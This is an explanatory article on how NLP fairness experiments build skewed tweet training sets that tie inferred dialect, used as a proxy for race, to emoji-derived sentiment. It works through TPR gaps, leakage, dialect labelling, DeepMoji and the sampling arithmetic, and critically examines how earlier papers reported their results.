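# Skewed training data in fairness experiments: the tweet sentiment and race protocol and the correlations it teaches

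## Why researchers build bias into training data

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into fixed categories, such as happy and sad. Developers train it on examples labeled with the right answers, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Writing also contains clues about its author, and a trained classifier may make more mistakes on one group's writing than on another's. Researchers often create this problem deliberately so they can study it. In a widely used version of the experiment, they label tweets by sentiment, which they infer from emoji, and by dialect, which software infers from wording and location. The dialect, either African-American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE), stands in for the author's race. The researchers pick training tweets so that most happy ones are in AAE and most sad ones are in SAE, then test the classifier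 on tweets in which dialect does not predict sentiment.

### The hiring problem

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, motivated the design with a hiring example, in which a classifier judges from a CV whether someone is suited to a managerial post. Half the CVs in its training data are managerial and half are not, so the data look balanced by outcome. But because of existing social biases, women are rare in the managerial half and common in the other. Suppose men account for 800 of 1,000 managerial CVs and for 200 of the 1,000 others. A program that ignored qualifications and classified every man as a manager and every woman as a non-manager would be right 80% of the time. Training favours rules like this because they raise accuracy substantially.

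Deleting gender from a CV does not prevent bias, because other features can reveal the applicant's gender. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects this approach, called "fairness through unawareness", for that reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an Amazon hiring tool that favored men and could infer gender from the names of women's colleges, so removing applicants' names would not have helped.

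In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on real text. They collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations and trained three kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography. The fewer women an occupation had, the worse the classifiers tended to be at recognising its women compared with its men. The correlation between that gap and the share of women ranged from 0.82 to 0.86, and fell only to 0.71–0.74 when the researchers deleted first names and gendered pronouns.

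Something goes wrong on real data, but a correlation across 28 occupations doesn't establish the cause. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a dataset can tie a group to a label. In the CVs, women managers may describe the same work in different words (a presentation disparity), fewer women may hold managerial posts (a prevalence disparity), or whoever labelled the CVs may have marked down women with equal qualifications (an annotation disparity). Any of these could leave women with more errors, and a real dataset may contain all three. Studying the errors more closely won't necessarily reveal the cause, because Hardt and colleagues showed that no test can distinguish certain dependency structures using only the joint statistics of true labels, predictions and group membership.

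The effect of a dataset's make-up is also hard to predict. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, trained image and text models on data in which one group's share rose in steps from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not this training had included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none of them. These experiments vary how common a group is rather than how strongly it is associated with a label, so they bear on the CV case only indirectly. Still, they suggest that someone who wants to know the effect of a data imbalance will usually have to create the imbalance and measure the result.

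Elazar and Goldberg used tweets for their skewed training data because they knew of no public dataset on credit, insurance or hiring that had both labels they needed. They reasoned that if a classifier picks up tweet writers' race while learning something as harmless as sentiment, the same is likely to happen in more sensitive tasks.

### Representations, correlations and shortcuts

In these experiments, the *main label* is what the classifier should predict, here whether a tweet is happy or sad. The *protected attribute* is a trait the prediction should not depend on, here race as inferred from dialect. The classifier has two parts. An encoder turns the tweet into a list of numbers called the *internal representation* (300 numbers in Elazar and Goldberg's network), and a smaller network predicts the sentiment from that list. Ordinary training optimizes only the sentiment prediction, so the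 encoder can also record dialect if doing so improves that prediction.

Dialect helps a model predict sentiment when the two correlate in the training data. Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both follow the phase of the moon, so altering the tide would not change the light. A more practical definition for work on skewed data is a link between a feature and the main label that holds in the training data but not where people test or use the model. The correlation between dialect and sentiment in the tweets is spurious in both senses, because rewriting a happy tweet in SAE would not make its author sad and the link disappears in the test set.

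The CVs are a less clear-cut case. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that already exist in the world from those that a particular dataset introduces. The shortage of women among managers already exists in the world, whereas the researchers created the link between AAE and happiness in the tweet data.

A classifier that relies on a spurious correlation has learned a *shortcut*. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but fail under harder conditions, such as those of real use. In their simplest demonstration, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement.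 When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the objects were rather than what they looked like. A test on pictures arranged like the training set could not have revealed this, because a rule about position and a rule about shape give the same answers on those pictures.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that, for a class of regression models, relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on test data that resembles the training data.

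### Four measures of unequal treatment

Take an invented test set of 400 tweets, 100 in each of the four combinations of sentiment and dialect (the *cells*), and a classifier that gives these answers:

| Cell | Tweets | Answer "happy" | Answer "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, AAE | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Happy, SAE | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Sad, AAE | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Sad, SAE | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The classifier is right on 290 tweets, or 72.5%. In the formulas below, Y is the true sentiment, Ŷ is the classifier's answer, and Z is the dialect.

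The **TPR gap** compares true positive rates, the share of tweets with a given true label that the classifier gets right:

TPR(z, y) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = z, Y = y)

Gap(y) = TPR(AAE, y) − TPR(SAE, y)

The gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for happy tweets and 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 for sad tweets. Researchers often combine the gaps into a single figure by taking their root mean square over the labels, here √((0.30² + 0.20²)/2) ≈ 0.25. Some subtract this figure from 1 and report the result as "fairness".

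**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal true positive rates for the outcome that people want, such as getting the loan or the promotion:

P(Ŷ = happy | Z = AAE, Y = happy) = P(Ŷ = happy | Z = SAE, Y = happy)

Nobody gains anything from having a tweet classified as happy, so "happy" merely takes the place of "managerial" here. The classifier fails by 0.30.

**Equalized odds** adds the same demand for the other label. The classifier must also make the error of calling a sad tweet happy equally often in both dialects:

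P(Ŷ = happy | Z = AAE, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = happy | Z = SAE, Y = y), for y = happy and y = sad

The two sides are 0.90 and 0.60 for happy tweets, and 0.40 and 0.20 for sad ones, so the classifier fails on both counts.

**Demographic parity** ignores the true label and asks only whether both groups receive the answer "happy" equally often:

P(Ŷ = happy | Z = AAE) = P(Ŷ = happy | Z = SAE)

The rates are 130/200 = 0.65 for AAE and 80/200 = 0.40 for SAE, a difference of 0.25.

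Hardt and colleagues found two faults in demographic parity, and small changes to the example show both. Suppose another classifier labels as happy 90 of the happy and 30 of the sad AAE tweets, and 70 of the happy and 50 of the sad SAE tweets. Parity holds because each dialect gets 120 "happy" labels out of 200, but the classifier makes more errors on SAE tweets than on AAE tweets, whether happy or sad. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect classifier. If 80% of the AAE tweets and 20% of the SAE tweets were happy, such a classifier would miss parity by 0.60. It would still meet equalized odds, as any perfect classifier does, which helps explain why research on skewed data relies mostly on TPR gaps.

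### Leakage

All of these measures use the classifier's answers, whereas *leakage* concerns its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each tweet. After training the sentiment classifier, Elazar and Goldberg trained a separate network, the attacker, to predict dialect from these lists alone. With equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so anything higher means the representation carries information about dialect. The attacker needs training data in which dialect and sentiment are unrelated. Otherwise it could score well by detecting sentiment and guessing the dialect that usually goes with it.

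Their attacker predicted dialect with 64.5% accuracy from the representations of a sentiment classifier trained on tweets with no correlation between dialect and sentiment. A network they trained directly to recognise dialect reached 83.9%. The skew is therefore not the only source of leakage, and a representation can hold a good deal of information about dialect that the classifier may never use.

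Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested whether leakage and error gaps are related on the skewed tweets. An uncorrected classifier had a leakage of 87.9% and a combined TPR gap of about 0.39. Another model, given the dialect as an explicit input and trained to offset the skew, had a leakage of 100% but a gap of only about 0.10. Across the methods they compared, the correlation between leakage-based and error-based fairness was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. These coefficients are rough because they rest on five groups of methods with a few runs each, but the model with total leakage and a small gap shows that one quantity cannot be used as a substitute for the other.

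A representation without leakage does not guarantee equal error rates either. Elazar and Goldberg argued in an appendix that it would guarantee demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, but their argument works only for demographic parity. The classifier above that predicts "happy" for 60% of each dialect is a counterexample for the other two. If its representation contained only its prediction, an attacker could guess the dialect no better than chance, but the true positive rates for the two dialects would still differ by 0.20, for both happy and sad tweets. *Null It Out* (2020), which presents a method for removing protected attributes from representations, acknowledges a related difficulty, that gender may be unpredictable from the representations across a whole set of biographies but still predictable among the nurses.

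### The logic of a controlled skew

Researchers train classifiers on equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets, varying only the correlation between dialect and sentiment. The *skew*, s, is the share of AAE among the happy training tweets, which they set equal to the share of SAE among the sad ones. At s = 0.5, dialect does not predict sentiment. When s rises to 0.8, someone could guess the sentiment of a training tweet from its dialect alone and be right 80% of the time. The researchers train the same kind of classifier at several values of s and test each one on a fixed set with equal numbers of each combination of dialect and sentiment. They attribute any change in the errors as s moves away from 0.5 to the skew. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of skew "stereotyping" and uses the design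 to compare methods for reducing bias.

The balanced test set matters more for some measures than for others. If the classifier in the table were tested on 400 tweets with a skew of 0.8, there would be 160 happy and 40 sad tweets in AAE, and 40 happy and 160 sad in SAE. With the same success rate in each cell, the same classifier's accuracy would rise from 72.5% to 80%, and its shortfall from demographic parity would grow from 0.25 to 0.52. Its TPR gaps would stay at 0.30 and −0.20, because each true positive rate is calculated within a single cell and doesn't depend on the cell's size. TPR gaps are therefore roughly comparable between balanced and skewed test sets, unlike accuracy figures.

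Researchers can rarely run this kind of test on real data. As Jones and colleagues point out, the test requires a biased training set and an unbiased test set, and anyone who had unbiased data could simply train on them. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding the bias by hand, but the added bias may be simpler than the ones found outside the laboratory.

The comparison with s = 0.5 is essential because the gap there is not zero. In the tweet experiments of *Null It Out*, the TPR gap was 0.19 without any skew and 0.45 at a skew of 0.8, so the skew accounts for only the difference, 0.26. The other 0.19 must have another source, perhaps the pretrained encoder or emoji that mean different things in the two groups. The 0.26 itself combines two effects, because a skew of 0.8 ties dialect to sentiment and also cuts each of the rare combinations of dialect and sentiment, such as happy SAE tweets,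 from 25% to 10% of the training data, which leaves the classifier fewer examples of them. The scarcity probably has the smaller effect, since many thousands of tweets remain in each rare combination.

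## How the tweets get their race and sentiment labels

The skewed-data experiments treat every tweet as having a known dialect and a known mood, although nobody asked the authors about either.

### Dialect from census data and word choice

*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) collected AAE on a large scale, starting from an archive of 16 billion tweets sent in 2013. About 90 million had coordinates inside a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. The researchers wanted casual conversation, so they dropped retweets, tweets with links or with three or more hashtags, and all tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

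Census data give the percentage of residents in each block group who are non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian. Blodgett and colleagues averaged these percentages over all of a user's tweets, so a user's averages might be 60% black, 25% white, 10% Hispanic and 5% Asian. Under strong assumptions, these averages would be the probabilities of the user's race, but the researchers preferred to call them a "rough proxy" for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.

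A tweet's location isn't enough to identify its dialect, because neighbours write differently and one person may switch between dialects. Blodgett and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-membership model, which lets each tweet draw on four vocabularies, one per demographic group. Each vocabulary is a list of word frequencies. The model treats a tweet as if its author first picked a mix of the four vocabularies, usually close to the census percentages, and then drew each word from one of them.

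The fitting procedure works backwards from the words. It starts with a guess about which vocabulary each word came from and revises the guesses one word at a time, in 300 passes through the corpus. The probability of assigning word w, in tweet m by user u, to vocabulary k is proportional to

[(N(w,k) + β/V) / (N(k) + β)] × [(N(m,k) + α·π(u,k)) / (N(m) + α)]

Each N is a count based on the current guesses, excluding the word being revised. The left fraction is the word's frequency in vocabulary k, where V is the number of different words and β is a smoothing constant. The right fraction is roughly the share of the tweet's other words assigned to k, but the user's census percentage π(u,k) also counts, with the weight of α extra words. Blodgett and colleagues set α to 10. The tweets average about ten words, so the neighbourhood usually has about as much weight in this fraction as the rest of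 the tweet.

Suppose a tweet has ten words, and the procedure currently assigns three of the other nine to the African-American vocabulary. If the author's census figure is 60% black, the right-hand fraction is (3 + 6)/(9 + 10) = 0.47. If it is 10%, the fraction is (3 + 1)/(9 + 10) = 0.21. A tweet's final score is the share of its words that the model attributes to the African-American vocabulary, so the same text can get a different score depending on where its author lives. A distinctive word easily outweighs this difference. The spelling "iont", for "I don't", was 931 times as likely under the African-American vocabulary as under the others.

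Checking the results by hand was impractical, so Blodgett and colleagues looked for features of AAE that linguists had documented. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely under the African-American vocabulary as elsewhere, and 13 were at least 100 times as likely. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have spread into general use. They also searched for three grammatical constructions: "be" for habitual actions ("I be tripping"), "gon" for the future, and "done" for completed actions ("I done laughed"). Users whose language the model aligned with African-American neighbourhoods used these about 9 to 14 times as often as users it aligned with white neighbourhoods.

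The model does pick up AAE, but a higher score doesn't always mean more of it. When Blodgett and colleagues sorted tweets into ten bands by score, all three constructions peaked at around 0.7 to 0.8 and became rarer above that. They suggested that this was because tweets in the top band were short, averaging 7.1 words. The fairness experiments take their AAE tweets from above 0.8. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) reports that 41.7% of tweets in that range have five words or fewer. For each word in a four-word tweet, the neighbourhood counts as ten words and the rest of the tweet as three, so many of the highest scores may owe more to the author's location than to the text.

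### Sentiment from emoji

Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets whose dialect label had a confidence above 80%. They listed happy and sad emoji, along with typed emoticons such as :) and :(, and gave each tweet the sentiment of the symbols it contained, so no one had to read and rate the tweets. They then deleted the emoji so that the classifier couldn't use them to predict sentiment. They also removed tweets with emoji from both lists, duplicates, and tweets of fewer than three tokens (words or punctuation marks). This left 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development.

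Emoji are noisy evidence of mood. Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier reached only 67.4% accuracy on balanced data, and they found that many of the tweets it got wrong were ambiguous. "I can't take Amanda seriously" was labeled happy, and "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy" was labeled sad. The classifier predicted the opposite label both times, and a human reader might well have done the same.

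Label noise that differs between the dialects could create a gap in true positive rate (TPR) by itself, whereas equal noise would mostly just lower accuracy. Suppose 5% of the AAE tweets labelled happy and 20% of the SAE ones are really sad. A classifier that judged mood perfectly would then have TPRs of 0.95 and 0.80 on the happy labels, a gap of 0.15 even though the classifier is unbiased. Elazar and Goldberg observe that the use of some emoji is highly correlated with demographic traits, so this is a realistic worry. Measuring the problem would require human sentiment ratings of tweets in both dialects.

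### DeepMoji

Elazar and Goldberg trained their own encoder for the sentiment task, but most later studies use a ready-made one called DeepMoji. Felbo, Mislove and colleagues trained it to predict which of 64 emoji a tweet had contained, using 1.2 billion English tweets sent between January 2013 and June 2017 (*Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*, 2017).

DeepMoji first turns each word into 256 numbers. Two further layers read the tweet in both directions and each add 1,024 numbers per word that reflect its context, which makes 2,304 in total. The network then computes a score e_t for each word from these numbers, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

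a_t = exp(e_t) / Σ exp(e_i), v = Σ a_i h_i

Here h_i is the list of numbers for word i, and v is the list for the whole tweet. Words that help predict the emoji, such as "amazing", can get larger weights.

DeepMoji's first choice of emoji was right only 17.0% of the time, against 1.6% for random guessing, but it still learned something useful about sentiment. Felbo and colleagues trained it further on tweets that people had rated, leaving out the nearly neutral ones. It then matched the average of nine raters on whether a tweet was positive or negative 82.4% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a single human rater. A billion tweets' worth of emoji evidently contain a lot of information about mood, but the emoji in any one tweet isn't a reliable label. Felbo and colleagues point out that a writer may add a positive emoji to a rather negative text.

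In the skew experiments, researchers usually freeze DeepMoji, leaving its internal numbers unchanged, and train only a small network on its output. This makes training very fast. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) reports a training time of 35 seconds for its uncorrected tweet classifier.

Freezing the encoder also means that the skew can affect only how the small network uses the encoder's output. That output already contains plenty of information about dialect before the skewed training starts. Elazar and Goldberg trained an attacker to recover the race label from DeepMoji's output, and it reached 84.7% accuracy, slightly better than the 83.9% of their own network trained directly to predict that label.

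DeepMoji also has an advantage on the main label because it was already trained on a very similar task. The DeepMoji-based classifier in *Null It Out* reached 76% accuracy on balanced data, well above Elazar and Goldberg's 67.4%, so ambiguous tweets can't explain all of the earlier errors. However, some of the improvement may come from test tweets that DeepMoji was trained on. The dialect corpus dates from 2013, within the period DeepMoji's training data covers, so that data may include some of the test tweets with their emoji.

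### From dialect to race

Before anyone used the dialect labels as a stand-in for race, Blodgett and colleagues had warned that some African Americans don't speak AAE and some AAE speakers aren't African American. Blodgett and O'Connor were reluctant to call the two sets of tweets "AAE" and "SAE" because, strictly speaking, the model only captures language that correlates with demographics.

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018), in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, provide the most direct test of the race labels. They surveyed Twitter users about their race and collected their tweets. The sample included 374 African Americans, 3,182 white users and smaller Latino and Asian groups. They also trained classifiers on the Blodgett corpus, assigning a user to a group if more than half of that user's tweets scored above 0.8 for it. They measured performance by AUC, the probability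 that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. The average AUC over the four groups was 0.970 within the Blodgett corpus, but the AUC for identifying African Americans in the survey was 0.729. A version that scored single tweets and averaged the results reached 0.802, while a classifier trained on the much smaller survey sample reached 0.866 from word counts alone.

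The inferred labels carry information about race, though much less than one would expect from the 0.970. Wrong labels don't account for all of the drop, since the survey also involved different people and probably later tweets. But these classifiers could use more than 100 tweets per user, whereas the fairness experiments depend on the label of a single tweet.

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar list several reasons why census data are misleading: the figures go out of date, African Americans are over-represented on Twitter, people who share their location are not typical users, and they may tweet away from home. AAE use is also associated with lower income and education, so the AAE tweets probably over-represent poorer African Americans. Inferring race from indirect evidence is nonetheless common. A scoping review, *Methods to establish race or ethnicity of Twitter users*, found 67 studies up to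 May 2021 that had determined users' race by hand or by computer, some of them using census data.

The labels are also circular, because the dialect model bases its score partly on the words of the tweet, and the sentiment classifier then takes the same words as input. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge this, calling the data an "extreme case" in which language is very predictive of the protected attribute. Their 83.9% measures how well a network can reproduce another model's label for a text, which is easier than identifying the author's race. The 80% threshold makes the task easier still by removing tweets with uncertain labels. A CV would probably reveal its author's race less readily, so leakage figures from the tweets are likely to overstate the risk for CVs.

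But the labels also reflect topic, and perhaps neighbourhood, as well as dialect. Elazar and Goldberg list tweets whose race label their attacker classifiers still recovered consistently after training meant to hide it. "Going over Bae house", labelled AAE, lacks the standard possessive, but "Getting ready for school", also labelled AAE, has no visible sign of dialect. In "I want to be tan again", labelled SAE, the clue to the author's race is the topic. These examples are not typical, because the training had presumably hidden the more obvious cases.

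Later papers sometimes describe the tweets' race labels as if they recorded the users' actual race. A table caption in *Null It Out* describes the AAE tweets as "written by black individuals". Han and colleagues state in *Balancing out Bias* that they used only attributes "which users have self identified", although the same paper describes the race label of the tweets as "based on language use". The claim of self-identification is wrong for the tweets, because no user in the Blodgett corpus reported a race. The error doesn't affect the calculations, but it could lead readers to mistake a result about inferred dialect for one about black and white people.

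### Dialect as a ground of discrimination

One reply to these objections is that dialect matters in itself. If a classifier misjudges someone's writing because it is in AAE, the harm is the same whatever the writer's race, so the data can test for dialect bias even where they can't test for racial bias. I find this argument convincing within its limits.

Recent evidence supports this reply. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared AAE tweets with their SAE translations, and six language models gave the two versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. It also cites a 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that prejudice against the dialect persisted in language models even after developers had reduced the models' overt racial bias.

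If dialect is what matters, the labels only need to identify AAE, which is a less demanding standard. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers of AAE judged 2,000 tweets from the Blodgett corpus. All three agreed on whether a tweet was natural AAE in 87.0% of cases, but this doesn't tell us what share of the tweets they found natural. The tweets also had at least ten words each, which excluded the very short ones that are so common above the 0.8 threshold. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the corpus labels indicate that a text contains elements of the dialect, not that a native speaker wrote it.

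Other ways of labelling dialect don't use census data. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, counted expressions from a dictionary of African-American speech. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) used a dialect density measure, which estimates how heavily a text uses known features of AAE. But this measure covers only features that academics have studied, while the Blodgett model can pick up newer ones, such as "thoe" (though) used for emphasis at the end of a sentence.

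The AAE and SAE tweets differ in topic as well as dialect, which weakens the data even as a test of dialect bias. Linguists deal with this problem through the matched-guise technique, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models, using pairs of tweets that express the same intent in each dialect. The skewed training sets contain no such pairs, so a classifier that seems to rely on dialect may partly be relying on topic.

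A test of racial bias would need tweets by people who had stated their own race. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar found such people through a survey, at a cost of $3 per participant per study. The 374 African Americans in their sample would supply nearly half a million tweets at the sample's average of about 1,300 per user. But with so few people, a classifier might learn individuals' habits rather than the group's.

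## How the skewed training set and the balanced test set are built

Once every tweet has a sentiment label and a dialect label, researchers create the bias by choosing which tweets to leave out of the training data.

### Sampling the four cells

The procedure starts with a large pool of labelled tweets, a training-set size N and a skew s.

1. Sort the pool into its four cells: happy AAE, happy SAE, sad AAE and sad SAE.
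2. Set aside equal numbers from each cell for the test set, and do the same for a development set, which guides choices during training.
3. From what remains, draw sN/2 tweets at random from each aligned cell (happy AAE and sad SAE).
4. Draw (1 − s)N/2 tweets from each misaligned cell (happy SAE and sad AAE).
5. Train on the combined tweets and test on the balanced set. For another value of s, repeat steps 3 to 5 with the same N and the same test set.

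With 100,000 training tweets and a skew of 0.8, this gives:

| | AAE | SAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Sad | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The development and test sets have 8,000 tweets each, 2,000 per cell. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) used a training set with 40,000 tweets in each aligned cell and 10,000 in each misaligned one, taken from a pool of 200,000 tweets with 50,000 per cell. The pool has to be much larger than the training set because a skew uses up the aligned cells first. If the development and test tweets came from the same pool, 46,000 tweets per cell remained for training, and about 84,000 usable tweets were left out of the experiment.

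The size of the test set limits how precisely anyone can measure a gap in true positive rate (TPR). Suppose a classifier gets 90% of happy AAE tweets and 60% of happy SAE tweets right, with 2,000 test tweets in each cell. The standard error of the 0.30 gap is

√(0.90 × 0.10/2,000 + 0.60 × 0.40/2,000) ≈ 0.013

so another random draw of test tweets could easily move the gap by 0.02. A test set of the same size with a skew of 0.8 would have only 800 happy SAE tweets, and the standard error would rise to 0.018. Published error bars can look much tighter than this. In *Diverse Adversaries*, the uncorrected classifier has a TPR gap with a standard deviation of only 0.003, but that figure covers ten training runs on the same split, so it leaves out the luck of the draw.

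Han and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on the development set, and used the same set to tune the strength of their bias repair. A balanced development set favours versions that rely less on dialect. Someone with only biased data would have to use it to choose a version, and would probably end up with one that relied more on dialect.

### The statistics of a skew

To calculate the correlation between dialect and sentiment, score each tweet 1 if it is happy and 0 if it is sad, and likewise 1 for AAE and 0 for SAE. Both scores average 1/2 and have a variance of 1/4. The share of tweets that score 1 on both is s/2, so

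covariance = s/2 − (1/2 × 1/2) = s/2 − 1/4

correlation = (s/2 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 2s − 1

A skew of 0.8 therefore gives a correlation of 0.6. A skew below 0.5 would make the correlation negative, with AAE more common among the sad tweets.

Another way to measure the link is to ask how much knowing the dialect reduces uncertainty about the sentiment. With equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Once someone knows the dialect, the uncertainty that remains is

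H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

so dialect carries 1 − H(s) bits of information about sentiment. At a skew of 0.8, this is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

The simplest rule that uses only dialect answers "happy" for every AAE tweet and "sad" for every SAE tweet. It is right on the aligned cells and wrong on the others. These are the figures for 100,000 training tweets:

| Skew | Tweets in each aligned cell | Tweets in each misaligned cell | Correlation | Bits | Dialect rule, matched test set | Dialect rule, balanced test set |
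|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 35,000 | 15,000 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 80% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 50,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

The correlation rises in even steps, but the information dialect gives about sentiment rises by larger amounts at each step. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.03 bits, while going from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.16. If a classifier's errors also grow slowly at first and then faster, this alone may explain the pattern.

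A real classifier can't follow the dialect rule exactly, because its only input is the text and it has to infer the dialect label. Elazar and Goldberg's network predicted that label with 83.9% accuracy. If its mistakes were equally common in all four cells, a rule based only on its predictions, with no analysis of mood, would still do much better than guessing on a matched test set with a skew of 0.8, scoring 0.8 × 0.839 + 0.2 × 0.161, or about 70%.

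### Why equal totals leave the correlation in place

The training set above has as many happy tweets as sad ones and as many AAE tweets as SAE ones. This is true at every value of s, so the skew can't be determined from these totals. Once the totals are fixed, the count in one cell of the two-by-two table determines the other three. If 40,000 tweets are happy and AAE, then 10,000 must be happy and SAE, 10,000 sad and AAE, and 40,000 sad and SAE. With 25,000 happy AAE tweets, all four counts are equal.

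For the same reason, balancing the dialects does not remove the skew. A common way to balance groups is to give more weight to examples from rarer groups. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues point out that this makes no difference on the skewed tweets. AAE and SAE each account for half the data, so every tweet gets the same weight. Removing the correlation requires equal dialect shares within the happy tweets and within the sad ones.

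Calling the data "balanced" can therefore mean either that all four cells are equal or only that the totals are.

### How the protocol developed

Elazar and Goldberg introduced the 80/20 design and applied it to four pairs of labels, including sentiment and race. In the other three, the researchers deleted mentions of other users from the tweets, and the classifier predicted whether a tweet had contained one. The protected attribute in these pairs was race, gender or age. The gender and age labels came from a separate dataset of 436 Twitter users whose LinkedIn profiles annotators had consulted. The design therefore doesn't depend on dialect labels, although most later work on tweets uses them.

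Elazar and Goldberg tested each pair in only two conditions, balanced and 80/20, and reported results on their development data. *Null It Out*, which they co-wrote, extended the sentiment and race experiment to skews of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Its data had 50,000 tweets for each sentiment and 50,000 for each dialect, and only the proportion of each dialect within each sentiment changed. Testing several skews can show whether a classifier's errors grow with the correlation, which is better evidence of cause than a single comparison.

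*Diverse Adversaries* kept only the 0.8 condition, as a 40/10/10/40 split of the four cells, and stated that the test data were unbiased. *Balancing out Bias* reused the same training, development and test tweets. Sharing a split makes debiasing methods easier to compare, but without the 0.5 condition, readers can't tell how much of the original gap came from the skew.

### The test set in *Null It Out*

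*Null It Out* doesn't state whether its test set was balanced or had the same skew as the training data. This choice affects every accuracy figure in its tweet experiment.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) published the paper's code in *nullspace_projection*. The script that runs the tweet experiment, *run_deepmoji_debiasing.sh*, splits the data into training, development and test sets once, before setting any skew. It then passes each of the four skew values to the component that reads the data for the sentiment classifier. The later steps, which extract the classifier's representations and apply the repair, have no skew setting. The script therefore sets the training skew but doesn't show how the test tweets were sampled. According to the project's instructions, the paper's evaluation is in a separate notebook.

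The paper's own numbers are more informative. At a skew of 0.8, the uncorrected classifier had an accuracy of 84% and a TPR gap of 0.45. Suppose the gap was this large for both happy and sad tweets. On a balanced test set, half the tweets are in the misaligned cells, so even a classifier that made no errors on the aligned cells would reach only

(1.00 + 0.55)/2 = 77.5%

That is well below 84%. A balanced test set could produce the reported accuracy only if the gap were much larger for one sentiment than for the other.

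A test set with the same skew as the training set easily fits the results. If the classifier correctly labeled 93% of the aligned tweets and 48% of the misaligned ones, the gap would be 0.45 and the accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 84%. The same classifier would score 70.5% on a balanced test set. Han, Baldwin and Cohn trained a similar classifier on the same encoder's output, also at a skew of 0.8, and it scored 71.6% on balanced data.

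*Null It Out* therefore almost certainly used a matched test set. Elazar and Goldberg probably did the same when they measured sentiment accuracy, which rose from 67.4% on their balanced data to 79.5% on their skewed data. Relying on dialect wouldn't help a classifier with balanced tweets, so the 12-point rise makes sense only if the development set was skewed too. The accuracies in these two papers are therefore not directly comparable with those measured on balanced data. A repair that stops a classifier from relying on dialect will tend to lower measured accuracy more on a matched test set than on a balanced one.

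### Two ways to change the proportions

The procedure above creates a skew by *subsampling*, or leaving tweets out. *Weighting* keeps every tweet but makes some count more than others. Each tweet's weight multiplies its contribution to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

Weights can create a skew in balanced data. Each cell starts with a quarter of the tweets, and the aligned cells should each end up with a share of s/2, so the weights are

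aligned: (s/2)/(1/4) = 2s

misaligned: ((1 − s)/2)/(1/4) = 2(1 − s)

For a skew of 0.8, every aligned tweet counts 1.6 times and every misaligned tweet 0.4 times.

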